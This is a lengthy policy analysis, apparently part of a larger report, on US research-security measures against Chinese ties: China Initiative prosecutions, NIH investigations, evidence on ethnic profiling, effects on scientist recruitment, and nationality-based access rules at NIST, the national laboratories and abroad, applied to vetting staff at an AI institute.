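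Some researchers did steal trade secrets. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple, worked for about ten years at the research institute of a children's hospital in Ohio. In 2020 they pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal its trade secrets, which they used to set up a company in China. Each went to prison for about two and a half years or more. Their cases differ from those of Hu and Tao because prosecutors could identify what the couple had taken.

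Some disclosure cases ended in convictions. According to a Department of Justice complaint, Zhengdong Cheng, a materials scientist at Texas A&M University, directed an institute at a university in Guangdong while working on a NASA grant. He pleaded guilty to making false statements to NASA and agreed to repay $86,876 and pay a $20,000 fine. His 13-month sentence matched the time he had already spent in jail. Thomas (2022), in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*, also reported that a jury convicted Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, of tax offenses over a Chinese bank account but acquitted him of lying to the National Science Foundation. Xiao received a year's probation and a $600 fine.

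Officials also argued that prosecutions would deter others. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress in April 2021 that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases linked to the Chinese government. An open case is only a suspicion, and the five dropped visa cases show that such suspicions can be weak. Demers said that about 1,000 Chinese researchers had left the country after the visa arrests, and officials believed that some of them worked for the Chinese military. Nobody knows how many were doing anything wrong, and some innocent people would also have left out of fear.

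The most persuasive claim for the campaign is that it improved disclosure. Before 2018, many universities asked few questions about foreign posts, and funders rarely checked the answers. Both now do much more. But officials could have achieved much of this by rewriting the disclosure forms and warning researchers that they would enforce them. Nobody can separate the effect of the arrests from that of the new rules. Fear of prosecution also drove some scientists away from legitimate work.

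Prosecutors have continued to win theft and export cases without the initiative. In January 2023 Jonathan Soong, who worked for a NASA contractor, pleaded guilty to secretly sending aviation software to a university in Beijing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Castro Valley Resident Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting American Aviation Technology To Beijing University* (2023). The charge concerned the software itself, so prosecutors did not have to use an omission on a form as a proxy for theft.

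### The NIH investigations

NIH dealt with most of its suspicions without going to court. In 2018 it warned more than 10,000 institutions about foreign attempts to exploit American research. It then wrote to universities and hospitals about individual scientists whose publications or other records showed Chinese posts or grants that were missing from their NIH paperwork. Because the institution formally holds an NIH grant, the agency could ask it to investigate and to remove the scientist from the project.

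By March 2023, according to the journal *Science*, NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists. Of these, 103 (about 42%) had lost their jobs. More than a fifth of the 246 could not apply for new NIH money, some for up to four years. Institutions told the agency in only 14 cases that they had found nothing to support its suspicions.

That figure suggests that most of the omissions NIH found were real, although institutions had a reason to agree with NIH because they depended on it for much of their research money. In criminal trials, prosecutors also had to prove that the researcher had knowingly told a material lie. The totals do not show how serious the violations were. Some scientists had secretly run laboratories in China, while others may have left out an honorary title.

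Administrative action ended far more careers than the courts did. A university can dismiss someone in private and on weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict. Scientists who resigned rarely got a public ruling that could clear them. Randy Katz, then head of research at the University of California, Berkeley, told Congress about a researcher he considered innocent. The researcher agreed to stop applying for grants for a time to avoid displeasing a funder. Katz was worried about funders in general and said researchers lacked a fair process in hundreds of cases.

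The National Science Foundation used a wider range of penalties. By late 2021 it had suspended 24 grants and terminated 16 after investigations by its inspector general, and it had barred four researchers from future funding. Suspending a grant does less damage than arresting a researcher and is easier to reverse. Administrative action is still the better way to deal with an undisclosed post, but only if the researcher can see the evidence, answer it and appeal to someone who did not make the accusation.

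### Matching the response to the fault

When Olsen closed the initiative, he said his division would examine evidence of intent, materiality and a link to national or economic security before deciding whether to prosecute a research case. Researchers who voluntarily corrected an omission would be less likely to face charges. A vetting office can use similar tests for much smaller decisions. It needs to know what the rule was when the person filled in the form, whether they understood it and whether a true answer would have changed anything. If the question concerns a grant, the office should ask the funder before accusing anyone.

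| What the office finds | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| An omission caused by an unclear question, or one that would have changed nothing | Correct the record and rewrite the question |
| An outside job that the person declared but that conflicts with their work | Change the job, the hours or the person's access |
| A knowing lie about a tie that would have affected access or funding | Suspend access to unreleased models, start disciplinary proceedings and tell the funder |
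| Signs that someone has copied or sent out protected files | Cut all access at once, preserve the logs and call the police or security service |

Under this scheme, Tao would probably have faced discipline, and Chen would at most have had to correct a form. The example institute could not investigate the last kind of case alone, but it could preserve the evidence for outside investigators.

Tips need checking before anyone acts on them. A tip exposed Linwei Ding's thefts at Google, while the accusations against Tao came from someone who had tried to extort money from him. In both cases an employer could have started by examining its own records, which would have done less harm than questioning the suspect's colleagues. If the records do not support a suspicion of theft, the office should write that down and close the matter. It can still deal with an undeclared job, but should not treat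 it as theft.

Suspending access is also different from punishing someone. If one of the 12 people who can copy weights comes under serious suspicion, the institute may have to suspend that permission the same day, before it knows whether the suspicion is justified. It can keep paying the person and give them other work while it investigates. If it finds nothing, it should restore the permission and make sure later reviewers do not count the suspension against them. Prosecutors made a similar mistake in Tao's appeal when they argued that his omission must have been material because the agencies had suspended his grants. The judges pointed out that the agencies suspended them shortly after the government indicted him.

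## The dispute over profiling and the cost to recruitment

Investigators kept pursuing Anming Hu and Franklin Tao after failing to find evidence that either was a spy. Critics of the China Initiative say the government was quicker to suspect scientists like them because of their Chinese ancestry. This matters to an institute because its security staff could show the same bias, and because many of the researchers it hopes to hire believe the government did.

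Profiling means treating people as suspects because of their ancestry or origin rather than their conduct. The accusation combines three claims that need separate evidence: that investigators looked harder at people of Chinese descent, that prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence, and that courts treated them more harshly. Gorski and Toomey make the first two claims in *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper*. They argue that senior officials encouraged agents to find cases that fit the initiative, and that agents then read innocent facts as signs of guilt. They are not neutral, because both are lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents a physicist suing the government over a mistaken prosecution in 2015.

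An employer can reasonably ask about a researcher's contract with a Chinese university because, unlike ancestry, it is something the researcher chose. But people born in China are much more likely to have such contracts, so even a rule about ties that is applied in good faith will affect them most.

### What a high share can prove

Nearly 90% of the people charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage, according to a 2021 count by MIT Technology Review. That figure alone does not prove bias, because the Justice Department defined the program by links to China, and someone accused of stealing for a Chinese company is likely to have a connection to the country. Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, examined trade secret prosecutions since 1996 and found that 75% of defendants in cases said to benefit China had Chinese names, compared with 10% in cases said to benefit the United States.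 China's talent programs were also designed largely to bring Chinese scientists home, and recruiters usually start with people who speak the language and have family or colleagues there.

The high share does not show that the government acted fairly either, because agents who search for hidden Chinese jobs will not find a professor who is hiding a Saudi one. To judge whether prosecutors were fair, researchers have to compare people accused of the same offense.

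The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows such a comparison because it covers the theft of trade secrets for anyone's benefit, including an American competitor's. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) uses court records on 276 defendants in 190 cases brought under the act between 1996 and 2020. The records rarely give a defendant's race, so Kim inferred it from names: 137 defendants had Western names, 104 had Chinese names and 25 had other Asian names. People of Chinese descent made up 16% of defendants before 2009 and a majority from 2009 to 2020.

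| Outcome | Chinese names | All Asian names | Western names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not convicted, or convicted only of false statements or similar offenses | 25% | 26% | 11% |
| Sent to prison, if convicted | 80% | 75% | 51% |
| Average sentence, if convicted | 27 months | 23 months | 12 months |
| Denied bail | 8.2% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| Justice Department issued a press release about the charges | 83% | 80% | 51% |

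The first row matters most to the accusation of profiling. Kim describes these defendants as possibly innocent, though prosecutors can also drop a case because a court excludes evidence. The sentencing gap is harder to interpret because Kim could not control for the value of what each person stole. The bail figures involve very few people, about two of the Western-named defendants (1.6%) and at most nine of the Chinese-named ones (8.2%). Still, the fear that defendants would flee had little support, since only one of the 249 people released on bail absconded. He was a Chinese citizen, but 25 other Chinese citizens released on bail did not flee.

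Kim carried out the study with the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans that campaigns against discrimination. His earlier *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, on cases up to 2015, found a similar gap and considered benign explanations for it. The two studies share many cases, so the later one is more an update than an independent confirmation.

### A test for prejudice

Fang and Li tried to separate prejudice from the possibility that Chinese suspects were more often guilty. If prosecutors require equally strong evidence against everyone, they will charge more members of a group that commits more thefts, but those cases should fail no more often than others. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against that group, its cases should fail more often. Fang and Li therefore compared how often cases failed, rather than how many Chinese-named people prosecutors charged.

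The study covers 253 cases with 419 defendants, including some companies, up to June 2021. Among defendants whose cases had ended, judges or juries cleared 30 of 99 with Chinese names (30.3%) and 39 of 215 others (18.1%). The gap was about as large among American citizens alone, so it cannot be explained only by prosecutors rushing to charge foreigners who might leave.

Averages can mislead in a test like this. If prosecutors have overwhelming evidence against most defendants in a group, few of the group's cases will fail, even if they charge the rest on flimsy grounds. Fang and Li therefore also compared borderline cases, such as those in which a court convicted one defendant and cleared another, and found a similar gap. But they identified borderline cases partly by outcome, which is what they were trying to explain.

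The comparison also leaves out the 33 defendants listed as fugitives, 24 of whom had Chinese names, because their cases are still open. If guilty people are more likely to stay away, the remaining defendants will include a larger share of innocent people than the full group. Counting every fugitive as guilty would reduce the failure rates to 24% for Chinese-named defendants and 17% for others, cutting the gap from 12 percentage points to seven. That assumption is probably too harsh. Fang and Li describe an engineer who was in China when prosecutors charged her, later returned to face trial and was acquitted on every count.

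Prosecutors might also bring weaker cases when they think a theft helped a foreign government, whatever the suspect's ancestry. They would then lose more of those cases, and most of the defendants would have Chinese names. The figures are reasonable evidence that prosecutors brought weaker cases against defendants with Chinese names, but the simple comparison cannot show whether they did so because they suspected foreign government involvement or because of prejudice.

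They also provide little evidence about professors. Only 3% of the cases in Kim's study involved theft from academic or government research institutions, and most of the China Initiative academics faced other charges. Nobody has compared them with a similar group of professors who hid jobs in a country such as France, and there may be too few known cases for a comparison.

The most direct evidence of profiling concerns a security office inside the Commerce Department, the parent of NIST. Gorski and Toomey cite a 2021 Senate committee report, which found that the office had for years carried out baseless and discriminatory investigations of employees of Asian descent and had no legal authority to conduct criminal inquiries. One target was Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist who had used an office password that a colleague had shared and had given the wrong year for a trip to Beijing. Prosecutors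 charged her in 2014 and dropped the case five months later. An institute's vetting office would resemble this unit more than a team of federal prosecutors, because it would also investigate its own colleagues with little outside supervision.

### The government's reply

Officials answered the profiling charge mainly by pointing to China's conduct. Fang and Li quote the Justice Department's 2020 statement that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of its trade secret cases had some connection to China. Supporters such as the Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative research organization, add that the initiative also reached out to businesses and research institutions that Chinese influence efforts might target.

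These replies justify paying attention to China's government, but they don't address the complaint that prosecutors brought weaker cases against people of Chinese descent. When Olsen closed the initiative in 2022, he acknowledged a harmful perception of bias but did not concede that the bias was real. He described his review as forward-looking. It was mainly meant to determine whether the program still suited the department's needs, and it did not audit the fairness of past decisions. Olsen did accept that lost trust damages security by alienating the communities that China's government itself targets.

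NIH made a similar admission in 2024. Its director, Monica Bertagnolli, said government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues, according to *Pandora's Box*, a column on health research. The perception of profiling matters almost as much for recruitment as whether it occurs, because researchers choose between job offers based on what they believe.

### Fear among scientists

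*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. During the survey, prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen and the Justice Department ended the China Initiative. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89% of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

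About 84% of the researchers who wanted to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, a fear that institutes can do something about. Fewer, 66%, worried that working with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion.

These percentages probably overstate the fear. Xie and colleagues had no complete list of Chinese-origin scientists to sample from, and they ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which scientists founded in response to Chen's arrest. Worried scientists were presumably more likely to reply. Two similar surveys gave consistent results, though they may share the same bias. Respondents who explained why they felt unsafe cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which had risen during the pandemic, almost as often (65%) as government investigations (67%).

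Scientists who consider leaving may not do so. To measure actual moves, Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to identify scientists who had moved from US institutions to Chinese ones. By 2018, the yearly number of junior scientists returning was four to five times its 2005–2010 level. By 2021, it was five to six times that level, except in the life sciences. The rise therefore began long before the initiative and then accelerated in most fields. China was also spending heavily on science and recruitment in those years. The number of Chinese scientists in the United States had also grown, so more would have returned even if each scientist's chance of leaving had stayed the same.

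The returnees were still few compared with those who stayed. The migration figures cannot show how many would have remained without the arrests.

### Comparing exposed scientists with others

Two later studies are more informative because they have comparison groups. Both follow American scientists who had published with colleagues in China and compare them with scientists whose foreign co-authors came only from other countries. If the first group's fortunes worsen more after 2018 than the second's, tension with China may explain the difference.

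Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied the NIH investigations by comparing 35,140 life scientists who had co-authors in China with 78,086 who had co-authors elsewhere abroad. After 2018, the first group's output of papers in PubMed, the main medical database, fell by about 2% relative to the second group's, and citations of those papers fell by about 10%. Scientists with Asian names saw larger declines. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese partners and that this had made them less productive.

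Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied science and engineering more broadly. They matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 whose foreign collaborators were not Chinese. The two groups were similar in field, career stage, funding and citations before 2019. Afterward, the China-linked scientists received 17.5% less federal money a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others, and the losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing.

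Many of the China-linked scientists changed research topics. This seemed to protect some of them from losing money, but not those who were of Asian descent, early in their careers or in the most politically sensitive fields. A young machine learning researcher from China could belong to all three groups.

The funding gap has at least two possible causes, and the study cannot show how much each contributed. Reviewers may have rejected more of these scientists' proposals, or the scientists may have submitted fewer. Those who stopped publishing may have joined companies rather than emigrated, since scientists who move to Beijing usually keep writing papers.

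Both groups went through the pandemic, so the comparison removes its general effects. But China closed its borders for longer than most countries, which would have hurt scientists with Chinese partners in particular. Jia and colleagues found that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese collaborators. The pandemic is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

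China's attraction is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it would also most affect people with Chinese colleagues. Neither study can separate the effect of the China Initiative from the effects of the NIH letters, visa restrictions and general hostility of the same years. The tension as a whole seems likely to have caused a moderate loss of research, but the share due to prosecutions is unknown. Both studies also grouped people by their collaborations rather than their ancestry, so they measure the harm from suspicion toward China more directly than the harm from profiling.

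### What AI stands to lose

AI research in the United States depends heavily on people educated in China. The research group MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, identified 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 leading American universities. About 70% of them had a first degree from mainland China, and 90% had earned their doctorates in the United States. Nearly half of those hired in 2024 work on AI.

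Wang also found that about half of the 1,078 had started within the past seven years, and took this as a sign that universities were failing to keep older professors. That conclusion is weak because a snapshot includes only people who stayed, and a field that has been hiring quickly will have many newcomers even if nobody leaves. The Carnegie study described earlier followed individuals over time and found no mass departure of established AI researchers.

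Institutes may lose more from people who never come than from those who leave. In 2020, students from China on temporary visas earned 17% of American doctorates in science and engineering, according to Xie and colleagues, and about 87% of such graduates have stayed to work. In their survey, 86% of respondents thought it had become harder to recruit top international students than five years before. This figure reflects respondents' impressions rather than a count of applications, but studies of scientists leaving the United States omit students who chose Toronto or Beijing instead.

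A publicly funded institute is especially likely to lose recruits, because its jobs depend on public money and engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely in the survey to want to avoid federal grants. An AI company can offer the same people more pay with fewer government forms. If they go there, the country keeps their skills, but the public body that tests the company's models does not get them. The loss can also weaken security, since an institute with fewer good applicants will find it harder to replace an employee who has custody of model weights when it has reason to doubt that person.

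### A "China Initiative 2.0"?

In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel of the Asian American Scholar Forum that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Agents had searched the homes of some of his clients and stopped others at the border, but most of the investigations had not led to charges.

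Clay Zhu, another lawyer on the panel, said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement, which attracts less attention (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). The government also has less to prove in a civil case than in a criminal one. Such a shift would make arrests and acquittals, the old measures of the campaign, much less useful.

Some criminal cases have gone ahead. Federal agents arrested Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, in November 2025 and accused him of smuggling E. coli samples and concealing his membership in the Chinese Communist Party. He spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty to smuggling in April 2026 and was deported. Unlike most of the failed China Initiative cases, his involved a physical item he had brought into the country.

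Fisher and Zhu are well placed to notice an increase, but they are not neutral. Fisher defended Gang Chen, and defense lawyers meet only the people under suspicion. There is no public count of investigations to check their claims against. The Pentagon's August audits targeted universities' partnerships, not individual scientists, so they are better evidence of greater pressure than of a revived prosecution campaign.

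Congress has tried to restore the program openly. The 2024 House bill for a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, lapsed. A report attached to a spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year then called for re-establishing the original program (Tong, 2025, *‘It Won’t Take Long Until It’s My Turn’*). Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative administration, also called for this. Thousands of researchers and 82 civil rights organizations objected to the spending report, and lawmakers removed the call from it.

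Officials who favor strict enforcement say that undisclosed foreign ties distort the competition for public money. Allison Lerner, then inspector general of the National Science Foundation, told a House committee in 2021 that failing to disclose a foreign contract was not a mere "paperwork error", because universities and agencies use the information to decide who gets funds. Her argument is sound, but it applies equally to contracts in any country, and about 90% of the foreign interference cases that NIH raised with institutions between 2017 and October 2024 concerned China. The share is probably that high both because China ran the largest recruitment campaign, as NIH's supporters can say, and because NIH looked there first, as its critics can say.

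At a House hearing in June 2026, Democrats warned that a sweeping approach would discriminate against Asian Americans. One of them, Greg Stanton, also complained that the administration had closed federal offices that tracked foreign influence. If he is right, the government is investigating more researchers while losing some of the expertise it needs to judge which of them pose a risk.

### Reducing profiling in an institute

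Asking everyone in a post the same questions is the first safeguard, but an institute also has to check the answers the same way. Suppose all 60 people at the example institute who can query models fill in the same form, but a reviewer searches the publication records only of those with Chinese names. The reviewer will find omissions only among them. For each post, the institute should decide in advance how it will follow up. It could search everyone's publications, or a random tenth of them, and write down which findings call for a closer look.

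The first reviewer can also work without seeing the person's name, photograph or place of birth. To judge a summer job, the reviewer needs to know the employer, the pay, the contract terms and how close the work is to the institute's own. A degree from Tsinghua University may still hint at the person's origin, so the remedy is only partial, but it costs almost nothing. A second person can add the identity later to check for mistakes.

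Any refusal or restriction should come with written reasons that state which tie caused concern, what harm it could lead to in that post, and why a milder measure, such as suspending access during a summer abroad, would not be enough. If the same contract in another country would have been acceptable, the reviewer should explain the difference. "Links to China" is not an adequate reason, because it could mean being paid by a defense laboratory or having a grandmother in Chengdu. When NIH announced its reforms, the Asian American Scholar Forum's director similarly said that written policies increase transparency and reduce racial bias.

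The person should be able to read those reasons and appeal. The appeal panel should include at least one scientist who understands the work, and it needs a deadline. A visiting researcher on a one-year contract who waits eight months for an answer has effectively lost, even if the panel decides in their favor. Two or three weeks should be enough for most disputes about outside posts.

Finally, the institute should check its own record with a version of Fang and Li's test. It can count, by national origin, how many inquiries it opened and how many confirmed a problem. If inquiries into Chinese-born staff end without a confirmed problem much more often than the others, reviewers are probably starting them on weaker grounds. With only 72 people working on unreleased models, one or two cases would change the result, so several institutes would have to pool their figures. Until they do, an outsider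 could read every file that led to a restriction, along with a few similar ones that did not, and ask why the decisions differed.

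## Excluding people by nationality

Rules based on nationality don't require the interviews, contracts, written reasons and appeals needed to judge people individually, and American lawmakers and officials have turned to such rules more often since 2024. Some ban citizens of named countries, some limit how long any foreigner may stay, and some rank countries and require closer checks on people of certain nationalities. In early 2026, scientists at NIST, the US measurement laboratory, learned that the agency was combining a time limit with a ranking of countries.

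### The time limit at NIST

Researchers began hearing in January that NIST would restrict how long non-citizens could work there, but nobody showed them a written policy. On February 4, James Kushmerick, who directs NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, confirmed the plan at a staff meeting, several researchers told Physics Today. Eight days later, Boulder Reporting Lab published the details. International graduate students and postdocs would get two-year agreements and could apply for one more year. NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement personally. Laboratory heads would have to show that no qualified American was available before they took on someone from abroad.

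The order of the reviews depended on nationality. Researchers from "high-risk" countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, would face review by March 31. Those from "medium-risk" countries would follow by the end of September, and those from "low-risk" countries, such as the G7 members, by the end of December.

Doctoral students had the most to lose from the three-year limit. A government official estimated that NIST had about 500 international guest researchers, at least half of them probably students or postdocs. A science doctorate takes five to seven years, so almost no foreign student could finish one there. Time already served counted, so fourth-year students had exceeded the limit before they heard of it. Some students learned of the change when the end date of their agreement moved to March 31. NIST scientists understood that even permanent residents would have to leave.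 Staff at the University of Colorado Boulder looked for new laboratories for the students and money for their rent and food.

The limit was poorly targeted as a security measure. It treated a Canadian who calibrates clocks the same way as a visitor from a Chinese military university, apart from reviewing the Canadian later. Three years is also far longer than a thief needs. The chip designer Chenguang Gong took files within three months of joining his employer. Faster turnover can even increase the risk. If two students have to split a six-year project that one could have finished, two people learn its unpublished methods instead of one.

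Congressional staff had sent NIST questions on January 28 and received no answer. On February 19, Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney, two Democrats on the House science committee, wrote to Burkhardt. They asked him to document the policy, list any action already taken against visitors and say whether supervisors could appeal, all by February 25 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They argued that the rumored changes went well beyond the 2023 recommendations of federal auditors, who had advised NIST to strengthen its disclosure rules and assess its security training. They also warned that a vague policy could intimidate visitors into leaving before anyone ordered them to.

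The deadline passed without a reply, though managers told scientists on February 24 that the decisions were not final. At a Senate hearing on March 5, Arvind Raman, the nominee for NIST director, said he knew of the matter only from press reports. He would not promise that current doctoral students could finish their work.

Burkhardt first wrote to researchers the next day, in an email denying that there was any "explicit ban" on foreign associates from any country or any mandatory limit on their stay. His denial is hard to reconcile with the shortened agreements, or with a NIST spokesperson's statement on February 17 that the policy changes were meant to minimize "risk to the nation". He also wrote that NIST was still reviewing its security rules, so a limit could return.

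By March 12, supervisors had told foreign researchers that the March 31 deadline no longer applied, and NIST had stopped shortening agreements. But it had not restored the original dates on those it had already changed, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), and public accounts do not make clear whether it later did. Some researchers were leaving anyway, and NIST was losing at least one industrial partner, because of a policy that had never officially existed. The head of that partner, the quantum computing company Icarus Quantum, said it would move out of Colorado to find facilities to make its devices.

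### The ban at the nuclear weapons laboratories

Since April 15, 2025, federal law has barred citizens and "agents" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of three of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons. Ambrose (2024) reported shortly before the vote that the final version of a defense bill contained the ban, and the bill became law later in December 2024. The Biden administration had objected to an earlier version of the ban, arguing that the laboratories already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024).

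The ban covers access to computers as well as buildings. In its *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*, Los Alamos National Laboratory told outside scientists that it would withdraw both kinds of access from previously approved citizens of the four countries. The ban should therefore prevent those citizens from using the OpenAI model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer.

At the other 14 laboratories, officials still decide case by case. Under the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order from March 31, the level of review depends on both nationality and the subject of the work. If someone from a "country of risk" wants access to a technology that the department restricts, the laboratory must explain in writing how the access would benefit the United States. Counterintelligence staff then vet the person, and an under secretary, one of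 the department's most senior officials, decides. The same person faces a lighter review for unrestricted work. Each approval lasts at most two or four years.

Many Republican senators think this is too lenient. In January 2026, 11 of them asked the department to keep all Chinese nationals out of every laboratory. They were especially worried about the Genesis Mission, the government's program to use the laboratories for AI research. Two of the 11, Mike Lee and Tom Cotton, wrote again on June 23 with figures for fiscal 2025, which the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) gives as follows:

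- about 1,900 Chinese nationals on short visits
- about 1,300 on longer research assignments
- about 2,100 in formal employment
- more than 5,000 occasions on which Chinese nationals used the laboratories' shared research facilities, in person or remotely

These figures should not be added together, because the last one counts occasions rather than people and an employee may also use the shared facilities. Press accounts have confused occasions with people. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) describes the same total of nearly 30,000 between 2021 and 2024 first as trips and then as individual visitors. The June letter doesn't say how many of the Chinese nationals worked on anything sensitive or identify any theft by them.

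### The GATE Act

Cotton introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in the Senate in March 2025. In August 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version, which would extend the ban to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries. The table compares the existing law (U.S. Code, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*) with Harrigan's bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, 2026).

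| | Existing law | GATE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Non-public areas of three weapons laboratories and related nuclear sites | The premises, information and technology of all 17 laboratories |
| Nationalities | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same, plus Cuba |
| Exempt | US citizens and permanent residents | US citizens and permanent residents |
| Test for a waiver | Admission serves US national security, and a background review has found no hidden military or intelligence tie | The benefits to the United States outweigh the security and economic risks |
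| Notice to Congress | At least 30 days before admission | Within 30 days after the waiver |

The energy secretary would grant waivers under the GATE Act after consulting the department's intelligence chief and a senior FBI official. In some ways this waiver would be easier to get than the current one, since the secretary could weigh scientific benefits and admit the person before telling Congress. But the secretary would have to certify each person separately. With more than 3,000 Chinese visitors and assignees a year, even a secretary willing to grant many waivers could hardly do this for most of them.

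The ban would take effect on the day the bill became law and would end existing approvals. The bill defines an "assignee" as anyone with approval for more than 30 consecutive days, which seems broad enough to include employees who are not yet permanent residents.

Neither version appears close to passing. Lee, who chairs the Senate energy committee, says that Democrats on the committee are blocking the Senate bill. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) record *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act* (2025) lists six co-sponsors for that bill, all Republicans, so the Free Beacon's prediction of broad bipartisan support looks optimistic. AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for the House version and no action since its introduction on August 13. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January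 2027 unless lawmakers pass them or attach them to another bill first.

### Four schemes outside the United States

Other countries combine nationality with an applicant's field or past institutions, or ignore nationality altogether. The British scheme has the longest public record.

| Scheme | Who is covered | Who decides | Time | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) | Postgraduates and researchers in listed subjects who need a visa, except certain nationalities | Foreign Office | 98% within 30 working days | About 2% in 2022 |
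| ETH Zurich: applicant screening | Applicants for master's and doctoral places and for research jobs | The university | No public figure known | No public figure known |
| Netherlands: screening bill | Anyone seeking access to specified sensitive knowledge, including Dutch citizens | The national government | Not yet in operation | Not yet in operation |
| Canada: named research organizations | Researchers on federal grants in sensitive fields | Federal funding agencies | Part of the grant decision | No public figure known |

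The United Kingdom's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) is meant to stop universities from passing on knowledge useful for advanced weapons. Foreign researchers in listed subjects, which include computer science, must obtain a certificate before they apply for a visa. Citizens of the EU, Switzerland, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were exempt as of 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays*.

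The Foreign Office nonetheless calls the scheme "country-agnostic" and gives this as its reason for not publishing refusals by country, according to a parliamentary answer recorded on the website Parallel Parliament. The description is misleading because an Australian and an Indian applying for the same post face different rules. Without those figures, outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat nationalities differently once people have applied.

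Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020, 951 in 2021 and 1,104 in 2022, according to Technology Times (2023). Much of the increase probably came from the scheme's expansion to new subjects in 2020 and to researchers as well as students in 2021. Officials received about 50,000 applications in 2022 and refused roughly one in 45. No one knows how many of the refused applicants would have done harm, or how many dangerous applicants were approved.

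Delays cause more complaints than refusals. In the first ten and a half months of 2025, the Foreign Office received 33,945 applications and took longer than 30 working days to process only 670 of them, about 2%, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). But some applicants have waited as long as six months, the member of Parliament Wendy Chamberlain told Times Higher Education (*‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers*). Universities reported equally long waits in 2022, when students risked losing scholarships because of them.

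The official figure also makes the scheme look slightly faster than it is, since thirty working days is six weeks and the target Chamberlain cited is 28 days. A minister decided in January 2026 that no new standard was necessary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2026). An institute can easily plan around a predictable six-week wait, but a small chance of a six-month wait is harder to manage because a project may have to hold a post open without knowing whether the person will arrive.

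ETH Zurich, which helped build the open model Apertus, announced applicant screening in 2024 to comply with Swiss export controls and sanctions. Its staff consider an applicant's country of origin together with previous universities, funding sources and intended field. Chinese students protested that the criteria would shut most of them out, and ETH replied that it was not excluding any nationality as a group. Considering these factors together is more precise than a ban, because a Chinese graduate of a civilian university who wants to study ecology can get a different answer from a graduate of a military one who wants to build drones. But a university has no intelligence records, so it has to rely heavily on what applicants write and on the reputation of their previous institutions.

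**The Netherlands.** The Dutch government published its draft law for consultation in April 2025. The law would screen people of any nationality based on the knowledge they want to access, and the government expected to check about 8,000 people a year. Dutch citizens are probably included partly because the country's Supreme Court ruled in 2012 against a rule aimed at Iranians. Universal screening avoids singling people out by nationality and can catch a citizen with a hidden employer, but it takes the most work because the government has to check thousands of people whom a nationality rule would exempt.

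**Canada.** Since 2024, Canada's federal funding agencies have refused grants in sensitive fields, including AI, if a researcher on the project has a current tie to a listed organization. The first list had about 100 organizations, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran. Researchers declare that they have no such tie, and the agencies can check. The rule applies regardless of citizenship, so it excludes a Canadian who works at a listed university each summer but not a Chinese professor who has cut all ties with one.

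This policy is the easiest of the four for an institute to copy, since the list is public and the question takes a minute to answer. But a military laboratory can evade it by changing its name or working through an unlisted university. The policy also governs grants rather than access, so, like the American disclosure rules, it can miss system administrators.

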